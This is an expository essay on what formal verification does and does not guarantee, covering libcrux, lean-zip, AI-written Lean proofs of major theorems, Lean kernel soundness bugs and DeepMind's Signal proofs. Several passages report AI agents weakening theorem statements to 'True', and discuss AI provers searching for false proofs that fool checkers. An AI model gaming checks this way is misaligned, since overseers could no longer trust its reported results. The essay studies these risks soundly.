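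The model's fault was that it described the messages of the handshake but not the moment when a device installs the key and starts to encrypt with it. Without that event, the model could not express the requirement that a device should not install the same key twice. The standard did not state this requirement clearly either, so programmers who followed the standard produced vulnerable devices. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020), by Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger, models key installation and the counters, and proves that the repaired protocol resists these attacks.

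### The libcrux dispute

In February 2026 two companies disagreed in public about what counts as a fault in verified code. The French company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Parts of it have proofs in F*, a language whose verifier passes proof obligations to a solver. On 5 February, Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries, in addition to one that someone else had reported in November.

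Cryspen answered a week later in a post called "The strengths and limits of formal verification". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", quotes the company as saying that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far and that it would be very interested to hear of any. Cryspen said one of the faults was in a substitute for a processor-specific instruction and another was in an unverified wrapper around a different library.

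Symbolic Software objected that Cryspen had ignored the other four, which it considered more serious. In one of them, a 32-bit message counter returns to zero after its largest value, so the encryption reuses a number that it must use only once. This is the same kind of failure as in WPA2. Cryspen, again as quoted by its critic, denied that the proposed repairs were "a good-faith attempt to improve the project's security posture". Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed repairs, then adopted them four days later under the name of Cryspen's chief executive.

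Faults in unverified code don't contradict Cryspen's claim, so Symbolic Software then examined the verified part. It reported three faults, all in the proofs for ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. The US government standard FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM, and Cryspen had restated the standard in F*.

The first fault is in rounding. ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. With division that rounds down, a program can get this result by first adding half of the divisor:

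(3329 × x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, rounded down

The F* specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. When d is 1 and x is 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832, but the right answer is 0. The specification is wrong for every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. Symbolic Software states that this is also true when d is 11, but there the specification gives the right answer for 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs, including 0.

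The second fault concerns encryption. ML-KEM represents a polynomial either as a list of coefficients or as a transformed list that makes multiplication fast. A program has to convert a transformed list back before adding it to a list of coefficients. The specification omitted this step in one of two nearly identical calculations, so it added a transformed list to a list of coefficients. According to Symbolic Software, both errors date from the first version of the file in August 2024.

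The Rust program did both calculations correctly, so it computed a different function from its specification. No valid proof can show that the two agree, and F* had never checked one. The project's build settings made F* accept the relevant part without checking it, although a status table in the documentation listed that part as verified.

The third fault is a lemma that falsely states that a function for extracting 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4,095, returns only numbers that fit in one bit. Someone had apparently copied the lemma from the one-bit version without changing the 1 to 12. F* would have rejected the proof if it had checked it, but by default the build skips modules that take a long time to check. Symbolic Software found no automatic run with the checks turned on.

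On this evidence, none of the three faults makes the program compute a wrong result. Cryspen's statement is still correct if "bugs in the verified code" means errors in the running program. But a customer who read the status table would have believed that a proof existed when it did not. Cryspen and Symbolic Software both have a commercial interest in the answer. In *Software Verification in Lean*, Bhargavan (2026) offers Cryspen's help to readers who want strong correctness guarantees, and Symbolic Software says he wrote the faulty specification.

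A few trial calculations would have exposed the rounding error, because expanding zero should give zero. To catch skipped proofs before publishing a claim of verification, a project can rebuild everything with all checks on and list every step that the verifier accepted without proof.

### lean-zip and the functions that do nothing

Kim Morrison, a developer of Lean, ran an experiment in early 2026 in which the language model Claude rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved theorems about it. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the work on the library, lean-zip, took about 660 sessions with the AI between February and April. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay on the website of Lean's chief architect Leo de Moura, presents its main theorem as proof that AI can already convert production software to a verified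 form. In ordinary notation it is

decompress(compress(d, level)) = ok(d)

for every compression level and every input d of less than 2³⁰ bytes, about a billion. The result "ok" means that decompression finished without an error.

Now consider these two functions:

compress(d, level) = d

decompress(c) = ok(c)

Suppose compress(d, level) = d and decompress(d) = ok(d), so that both functions leave the data unchanged. They satisfy the theorem for inputs of any size, because decompress(compress(d, level)) = decompress(d) = ok(d). Like the program that fills a magic square with zeros, they meet their specification but are useless. The theorem does not require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, or to follow the zlib format that other programs can read.

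The theorem also does not specify what decompress does with data that compress did not produce. Most files that people decompress come from other programs, and some come from attackers. A version of lean-zip that read its own files correctly and returned nonsense for all others would still satisfy the theorem.

Claude did not write such a program. The Lean version passed zlib's existing test suite, and lean-zip has further theorems about its parts. The evidence that lean-zip follows the format therefore comes partly from tests, and the main theorem adds that compressing and then decompressing data loses nothing. In *Lean*, a talk given in May, de Moura (2026) described the same result as having "proved the code correct". He also said that people still have to read a formal statement and confirm that it is what they meant.

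The size limit came from the proof, not from compression itself. Claude's proof used a maximum number of steps to show that decompression ends, and a limit of a billion bytes was enough to complete it. By June, slides from Lean (2026) gave a version in which the caller sets the largest output that decompress may produce, and the theorem holds for all inputs up to that size. Callers can use this limit to protect against small malicious files that expand into enormous ones.

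A programmer who wrote a decompressor for a different format, Zstandard, chose properties that say more about how the program works. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), he describes a function that builds the decoder's main table from the probabilities of the symbols. Each row, or state, has a symbol, a number of bits to read and a baseline. The decoder adds the bits it reads to the baseline, which gives the number of the next state. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove that whenever the function returns a table,

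- the table has the right number of states
- each symbol has the number of states that its probability calls for
- the next state is always one that exists
- for each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one state with that symbol leads there.

In a table of 16 states, for example, the symbol B might have states 2, 5, 8, 11 and 15. The decoder can move from these to states 4–7, 8–11, 12–15, 0–1 and 2–3 respectively, which covers all 16 without overlap. A function that only copied its input would not satisfy these conditions.

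The four properties still leave some room for error. They remain true if the rows of a correct table are reordered, but the decoder will then misread ordinary Zstandard files because the standard prescribes the order. A function that never returns a table also satisfies the theorem. The programmer also tested his function on the three sample tables in the standard, and those tests would catch both mistakes. Later researchers built automatic tests for such weak specifications.

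The weakest possible specification is "true", which every program satisfies, and Ladkin used this fact to argue against Fetzer. Wang and colleagues encountered this specification when AI agents translated CompCert from Rocq to Lean. The agents translated the definitions and theorem statements first and left most proofs for later. The translation compiled, but other agents compared it with the original and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True". Lean would have accepted a proof of each one. The researchers had scheduled this comparison before the main proof work, so they could restore the statements before anyone built on them.

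### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

In April 2026 a programmer tested the lean-zip library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and watching for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is his account of the test. He removed the theorems and documentation from a copy of the library so that the AI agent doing the testing would not give up because the code had been verified. In about 19 hours the agent ran the program almost 106 million times and found two faults.

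One fault was in the code that unpacks ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. An archive records the size of each compressed file. The program used this number without checking it against the size of the archive, so a 156-byte file could list contents of several exabytes. The program then tried to allocate that much memory and crashed.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read up to n bytes into them. The binary search fault was also a sum too large to fit, but this one was in the trusted base of every program written in Lean. Lean's developers prepared a fix. The proof also depends on Lean's kernel, and the developers fixed a soundness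 bug there in July, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

The agent found no memory faults in the code compiled from lean-zip's own Lean source. This result is important because memory faults are the usual cause of security holes in compression libraries written in C. The round-trip theorem contributed little to it, though, because Lean rules out most such faults in every program by requiring either a proof or a run-time check that an array access is within bounds. The memory-checking tools also would not have detected lean-zip decompressing a file to the wrong contents, so the experiment is better evidence about the language than about the theorem.

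### Where the faults were, and what the counts leave out

In the table, "unverified code" means a project's own code that has not been proved, and "assumptions" covers the models, runtime systems and other software that a proof relies on.

| Case | What people had proved or claimed to prove | Fault | How people found it | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled programs do only what the C program allows | Six cases of wrong code | Random programs, several compilers | Unverified code |
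| CompCert | The same | Two offsets too large for the processor | The same | Assumptions |
| Distributed systems | Clients see consistent data | 11 faults in communication, storage and use of memory | Code review, simulated failures | Unverified code, with one arguably in the assumptions |
| Distributed systems | The same | A missing requirement and an empty check | Code review, altered programs | Statement |
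| Distributed systems | The same | Three faults in tools, two of which reported success wrongly | Use of the tools, deliberate failures | Inference |
| WPA2 | The key stays secret and both sides are genuine | A device can install a key twice | Analysis of the protocol | Statement, because the model omitted installation |
| libcrux | The ML-KEM program matches the standard | Two wrong formulas | Reading the specification | Statement |
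| libcrux | The same | A false lemma that nobody had checked | Reading the proofs and build settings | Inference |
| lean-zip | Decompression recovers compressed data | A crash on a false file size | Fuzzing | Unverified code |
| lean-zip | The same | An overflow in Lean's runtime | Fuzzing | Assumptions |

A tally of the last column would not show where verified software usually fails. Eight of the eleven interface faults came from Verdi, so auditing a different system instead could have changed the distribution. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on source code and specifications, and they warn that they may have missed faults in operating systems or compilers. People are more likely to publish an audit that finds faults, and these five cases became well known because of their faults.

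The number of faults found does not show how many remain. A hundred million successful runs do not show this either, because a remaining fault may need an input that the fuzzer never produces. Two independent audits of the same system would allow a rough estimate, but none of these projects had two. If one team found 16 faults and another found 12, with 8 on both lists, the second team would have found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there would be about 24, and 4 of them would be on neither list. The estimate is too low if some faults are much harder to find than others.

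## Mathematical proofs found by AI and checked in Lean

Theorems in pure mathematics don't depend on networks, processors or memory behaving as a model describes. Readers of a machine-checked proof of one can therefore be misled only by its statement, its axioms or its checker. In the second half of 2026, AI companies announced Lean proofs for some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Two of these proofs are more than ten million lines long, so mathematicians have had to judge them without reading them.

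### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages give each expression a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and many reject a program that tries to multiply a number by a piece of text. Lean uses the same mechanism for logic. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term, or expression, of that type. This theorem says that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
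  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. It takes two propositions, p and q, and a proof h of "p and q", and gives the type the proof must have, q ∧ p. The second line is the proof, a pair made from the two halves of h in reverse order.

Lean's kernel computes the type of the second line from the inside out. Since h has type p ∧ q, its right half has type q and its left half has type p, so pairing them in that order gives a proof of type q ∧ p. This matches the type stated in the first line, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the halves were in their original order, the pair would have a proof of p where a proof of q is required, and the kernel would reject the theorem.

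Sometimes the kernel has to compute before it can compare two types. For example, the term `rfl` means that both sides of an equation are the same, and the kernel accepts it as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 only after reducing 2 + 2 to 4.

Mathematicians rarely write terms directly. They, or a language model, give short commands called tactics, which construct a term for the kernel to check.

### Axioms and unfinished proofs

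Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, uses three axioms:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as they treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that is not empty.

Together these axioms imply the law of the excluded middle, so anyone who rejects that law has to reject the Mathlib proofs that use it. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom that the theorem's proof uses, directly or through other theorems. For `swap`, the list is empty.

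Lean also lets people leave a proof unfinished. A file from the American Institute of Mathematics contains the line

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

where `sorry` stands for the missing proof. Lean prints a warning but lets later theorems use the result. As *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains, mathematicians can use this to work out rigorously what would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis. The gap remains visible, because the axiom list of every theorem that depends on a `sorry` includes a special axiom for it. The list also reveals `native_decide`, a tactic that, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns, hands part of the checking to the compiler and so enlarges the trusted base.

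A theorem can depend on an unproved hypothesis even when its axiom list contains only the standard axioms. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) reports that all 110 theorems in its Lean code use only those axioms, but one of its results depends on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which extends Riemann's conjecture to a family of similar functions. The Lean code takes two consequences of that hypothesis as premises, just as `swap` takes `h`. Premises are part of a theorem's statement, so they don't appear in the axiom list. The paper discloses this dependence, but a reader who checked only the list would miss it.

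### The Riemann Hypothesis

For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and it has exactly one differentiable extension to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which would tightly limit the error in estimates of how many primes there are below a given number.

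On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library but no conventional paper. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a non-profit that develops the language, endorsed it. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two comparison tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing definition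 of the Riemann Hypothesis.

The verifiers exported the definitions and proof terms from Alpöge's source files as plain data, which cannot run anything, and ran the independent checkers on that data. They did this because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean reads them, and a malicious program could tamper with the checking. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, other members immediately thought of ways to cheat it.

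Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks, which HeadTopics describes. He compiled every file and found that the main results used only the three standard axioms. The checker nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds, and con-leche, written in Lean, took 3 minutes 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files but accepted them once he raised it. His checks also covered Alpöge's proof of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, while the communities' statement certified only the proof of the original hypothesis.

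Somebody still has to read what the theorem says. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's statement is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = ½

where Re(s) is the real part of s. The condition s ≠ 1 looks odd, since ζ has no value at 1. But functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ a conventional value there, and the condition ensures that this value has no effect on the statement.

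The reader also needs to know that Mathlib's ζ is the same function as Riemann's. Its definition is long and indirect, but Mathlib includes proofs that ζ equals the sum above when Re(s) is greater than 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. These two properties determine the function everywhere except at 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described the library's treatment of ζ and its formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody had designed the statement to suit his proof.

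A definition written for a particular proof deserves more suspicion. In May 2025, González announced a Lean proof, free of `sorry`, that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis (*MENTA v6*, 2025). Five minutes later, another forum member pointed to a comment in the files that described the zeta function as a stub, a placeholder for something unfinished. If a stub returned 1 for every s, for example, it would have no zeros, so "every zero has real part ½" would be true but would prove nothing about the real zeta function, and the axiom list would not reveal the problem.

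Few mathematicians seem to doubt the result. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who was "98 or 99 percent certain" on the first day but said one had to make sure that Lean was "proving the thing that you want it to be proving". Most complaints have been about understanding. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł, who said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof leaves that question unanswered. Terence Tao said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

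Lean does not check whether anyone understands a proof, so these critics can be right even if every line is valid. Others have begun to simplify the argument. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team compressed it to about 76,000 lines. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a theorem needs this sort of restating before mathematicians can trust it.

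By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for solving the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes

Three months earlier Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians already accepted. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote the proof from 7 to 17 August 2026, following the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in the 1990s. The proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines, and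 uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Two outside tools accepted it: nanoda and comparator, which the Lean developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the other statements and usually checked whether each was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early. A false intermediate statement would have wasted their time, but it could not have made the final theorem false, because a sound kernel rejects any proof of a false statement.

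Readers who care only about Fermat's theorem can therefore ignore the intermediate statements, but anyone who wants to reuse one has to read it. For example, the agents proved Mazur's theorem, an important result about elliptic curves, only in the special cases that the argument needs. A mathematician who relied on the theorem's name could assume more than the agents proved. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) argues that producing proofs is not enough to give mathematicians formal results they can trust and reuse.

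On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put its results into Lean. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described related work with Alpöge but held back one result because its Lean verification was unfinished. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

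The statement of the Navier–Stokes problem is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs only whole numbers. A formal version has to define velocity fields, pressure, smoothness and finite energy. The Clay Institute's official description offers four versions, and proving any one would win the prize. Two say that smooth solutions always exist, and the other two say they can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, so a reader has to check which version a Lean theorem expresses. One commenter on the blog, after asking people who knew Lean better, thought a misstated problem was more likely than a bug in Lean.

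*Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) records that several groups have compared the Lean statements OpenAI released in October with OpenAI's manuscripts. The paper also distinguishes its own theorem from one of OpenAI's on the same problem, which asks whether electrical measurements on the surface of a body determine the conductivity inside. OpenAI proved that they do not always determine it if the conductivity can vary irregularly from point to point. The paper proves a uniqueness theorem for conductivities that vary smoothly, even if they depend on direction. The two theorems are compatible because their premises differ.

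### An Erdős problem with an easy reading

In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave a formal statement of Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem prover made by the company Harmonic. Aristotle proved the statement in Lean, but the problem had two readings, and this was the easier one. Early reports described the proof as the solution to a problem that had been open for almost thirty years.

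The problem concerns sets of different whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 form such a set, since ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the set, with each power used at most once. The answer depends on whether d⁰, which is 1, counts as a power.

| Reading | Available powers of 3, 4 and 7 | Extra condition |
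|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1, 3, 9, … and 1, 4, 16, … and 1, 7, 49, … | None |
| Harder | 3, 9, 27, … and 4, 16, 64, … and 7, 49, 343, …, or only those from some higher exponent onwards | The chosen numbers have no common factor |

With the 1s included, a short argument works. Suppose the powers are added from smallest to largest, and those used so far add up to S and can make every number from 0 to S. If the next power u is at most S + 1, then adding u to these sums gives every number from u to u + S, leaving no gap after S.

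To show that u is never too large, look at one of the chosen numbers d. If its first unused power is dᵉ, the powers already used add up to

1 + d + … + dᵉ⁻¹ = (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1)

which is at least (u − 1)/(d − 1), because u is the smallest unused power of any chosen number. Adding these amounts for all the chosen numbers gives at least u − 1, since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So S is at least u − 1, as required.

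Without the 1s, each of these sums is smaller by 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the argument guarantees only that S is at least u − 4, which does not rule out gaps. The harder reading also needs its extra condition, because if all the chosen numbers were multiples of 3, every sum would be too. Stefan Burr, Paul Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li posed the harder question in 1996, and Aristotle's proof does not answer it.

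Lean and Aristotle made no error. Erdős himself had later written about the problem without mentioning common factors, and the Erdős Problems website, which lists both questions, notes some doubt about which powers he meant to allow. The ease of the proof was a useful warning, because experts have reason to reread the statement when a prover quickly solves a problem they found hard.

### The soundness bugs of July 2026

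The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof of the conjecture, which he had produced with AI help and which contained no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

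The cause was an implementation fault: the kernel failed to check part of one complicated kind of definition. Lean's logical rules were sound, but the program did not apply all of them. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account, which together with Lean's release notes gives this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | A fix appears for an unrelated fault in nanoda, which Jeremy Chen had reported |
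| 22 July | Lean 4.32.1 fixes a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the Collatz "disproof" |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of "false" and reports it; the developers post a fix an hour later and release Lean 4.32.2 |

A kernel bug that allows a proof of "false" is the most serious kind, because every statement follows from "false". But anyone was unlikely to trigger this bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary input stage catches the faulty definition. To produce a false proof, someone has to bypass that stage and send the definition straight to the kernel. Unlike the bug fixed on 22 July, this one also got past comparator.

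The FRO promised to invest in more testing and more independent kernels. Lean's release notes urged anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the two faults were found so close together, but he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become good enough to find such bugs.

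Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces this to a low-level function for cutting up strings and reports that every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 has the fault.

### What independent kernels can and cannot catch

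If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a thousand and their faults were unrelated, both would accept only about one false proof in a million. This estimate works for honest mistakes, which have no tendency to trigger a kernel's faults, but not when something searches for a false proof that both kernels accept, because the search needs to succeed only once. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof may carry out such a search without anyone intending it to. Philipp (2026) therefore treats AI agents as adversaries in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, and reports soundness defects in three existing proof checkers.

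Different checkers can also share a fault. The July bug affected lean4lean as well, because its code for the same kind of definition is adapted from the official kernel. Philipp had separate groups of agents write two checkers for most kinds of proof, using different tools, but the second group read the first group's formal theories, so an error in those theories could affect both checkers in the same way.

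More kernels still help, as long as people maintain and test them. In late November, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public testing site, listed 36 checkers, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. Nine of them accepted at least one of the site's 97 invalid proofs, and the worst accepted six. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, but they could still have faults that the tests do not cover.

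A further step is to prove the checker itself correct. According to the communities' statement on the Riemann proof, both con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. If a checker had an oversight like the one in July, its correctness proof should be impossible to complete. Somebody still has to read the definition of "incorrect" that these correctness proofs use, and some other checker has to check the proofs.

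Understanding AI wrote that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. In July, two checkers did. For the Riemann proof to be wrong, at least five would need such bugs, even though two of them have been proved correct and the July bugs had been fixed several months earlier. Five is a generous count because lean4lean shares part of its design with the official kernel, but the result still looks very safe. If someone finds another kernel bug, anyone can recheck the exported proof with a repaired checker. nanoda took less than half an hour to check it.

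## The Signal messaging protocol: AI-written proofs and human-reviewed specifications

On 10 November 2026 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind announced machine-checked proofs about the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. AI agents wrote the proofs, and the researchers spent most of their effort on what the agents should prove. Nobody has a statement of what it means for a messaging app to keep conversations private that is comparable to the Riemann Hypothesis, which takes one line of Lean to state and whose meaning mathematicians have long agreed on.

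### Four guarantees

The protocol encrypts each message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. It has four main security goals:

- Secrecy: only the sender and the recipient can read a message.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from Alice really does.
- Forward secrecy: somebody who copies the keys on a phone today cannot use them to decrypt messages recorded earlier.
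- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, new messages eventually become secret again.

A conversation begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a shared secret. As Libnanews' *Signal* explains, Alice's phone can do this while Bob's is offline, because his has left the necessary information on a server. After the handshake, a mechanism called a ratchet keeps changing the keys. In simplified form, both phones hold a secret cᵢ, from which they compute the key kᵢ for message i and the next secret:

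(kᵢ, cᵢ₊₁) = H(cᵢ)

Nobody knows a practical way to run the function H backwards. A phone deletes cᵢ and kᵢ after use, so a thief who finds c₆ can compute the keys to messages 6, 7 and so on, but not to message 5. The phones also regularly create new random secrets and exchange public values computed from them, which makes an old cᵢ useless for messages sent after the exchange. In October 2025 Signal introduced the Triple Ratchet, which adds another exchange of this kind, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

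Suppose an attacker records every encrypted message Alice sends Bob and copies the keys from Bob's phone just after message 5 arrives. Message 4 is still on its way.

| Alice's message | Situation at the theft | Can the attacker read it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Bob's phone has decrypted them and deleted their keys | No |
| 4 | Bob's phone is keeping the key until the message arrives | Yes |
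| 6 and 7 | The attacker can compute their keys from c₆ | Yes |
| 8 | Alice sends it later, after both phones have created and exchanged new secrets | No, unless the attacker interfered with the exchange |

### Forward secrecy as a proposition

A first attempt at a formal version might be:

for every message m that A sends to B, the attacker never learns m

Whether this is true depends on what attackers can do. positive-intentions' *ProVerif Verification*, the documentation of a small project that implements the protocol, describes the usual symbolic model, in which the attacker can intercept, change and send messages on the network but cannot break the encryption itself. For forward secrecy, the model must also let the attacker copy every key on a phone. We write theft(X, t) if this happens to X's phone at time t.

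That power makes the first attempt false, because someone who copies Alice's keys before she writes can read what she sends next. The proposition needs an exception:

if the attacker learns m, then there was a theft from A or B before that phone deleted the key to m

But a program that never deletes a key satisfies this version. Every theft then happens before the deletion, so the exception excuses exactly the leaks that forward secrecy should rule out. The exception should depend on when the phones finish with the message. Let done(A, m) be the moment when A's phone sends m, and done(B, m) the moment when B's phone decrypts it:

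sent(A, B, m) ∧ learns(m) → theft(X, t) for some t < done(X, m), with X = A or X = B

A program now fails if it keeps its keys, because a thief who arrives after both phones have finished can still read m. In the example, the proposition covers messages 1, 2, 3 and 5.

Some cases still need a decision:

- If the server gives Alice an attacker's public key in place of Bob's, the attacker can read m without any theft. The proposition therefore has to assume that she has the right key, which Signal users can check by comparing "safety numbers".
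- Bob's phone leaves a supply of one-time keys on the server. If they run out, the first messages of a new conversation depend on keys that his phone keeps for longer, and a later theft may expose them.
- The attacker "learns" the message "yes" simply by guessing it. A symbolic proof avoids this by treating m as a random value.
- Signal's app keeps old messages for Bob to read. A thief with his unlocked phone can read them too, so theft(X, t) has to mean copying the keys and not the message history.

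The proposition does not protect message 8, because the theft happened before Alice sent it. Post-compromise security is a stronger proposition, which allows m to leak only if the attacker stole a phone's keys after that phone created the new secrets behind m's key. It holds only if the attacker did not use the stolen keys to take Bob's place in the exchange. According to Libnanews, Signal's documentation also distinguishes recovery from cases where the attacker still has access to the secrets.

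In the symbolic model the attacker learns either all of m or none of it, so a cipher that leaks half of every message may go unnoticed. Cryptographers therefore also use computational definitions. The attacker is now any program with a realistic running time. It chooses two messages of equal length, Alice's phone sends one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. The claim is

|Pr(the guess is right) − ½| ≤ ε

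where ε is a tiny number that depends on how hard the underlying cryptography is to break. This definition also deals with guessable messages, since knowing that Alice sent either "yes" or "no" doesn't help the attacker tell which. Thefts that give away the answer still have to be excluded.

### How people and agents divided the work

The technical paper *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. The Lean files are in a public repository, google-deepmind/code-verification.

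People worked with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into Lean specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not make its task easier by changing the specification. Agents then audited the result and flagged about 1 percent of the codebase for people to examine.

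The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. Lean cannot check whether those 26,000 lines match what anyone intended, so they have to be trusted. If the "codebase" was the Lean code, the flagged 1 percent was about 65,000 lines, which is more than the whole trusted part, so the two figures measure different things. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives only "over three million lines" of proof.

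DeepMind's theorems cover different kinds of attackers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from an attacker who gets a quantum computer later. Authentication in PQXDH still depends on mathematics that a quantum computer could break.

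The work took four weeks. seL4 took twenty person-years, which Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives as twenty years. If the DeepMind paper's nine authors had all worked full-time, four weeks would be about 0.7 person-years. This is still a large reduction, although the projects proved different things and the figure leaves out computing costs, which Google has not disclosed. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that Signal's earlier verification work had helped them go faster, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

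### Why they verified machine code

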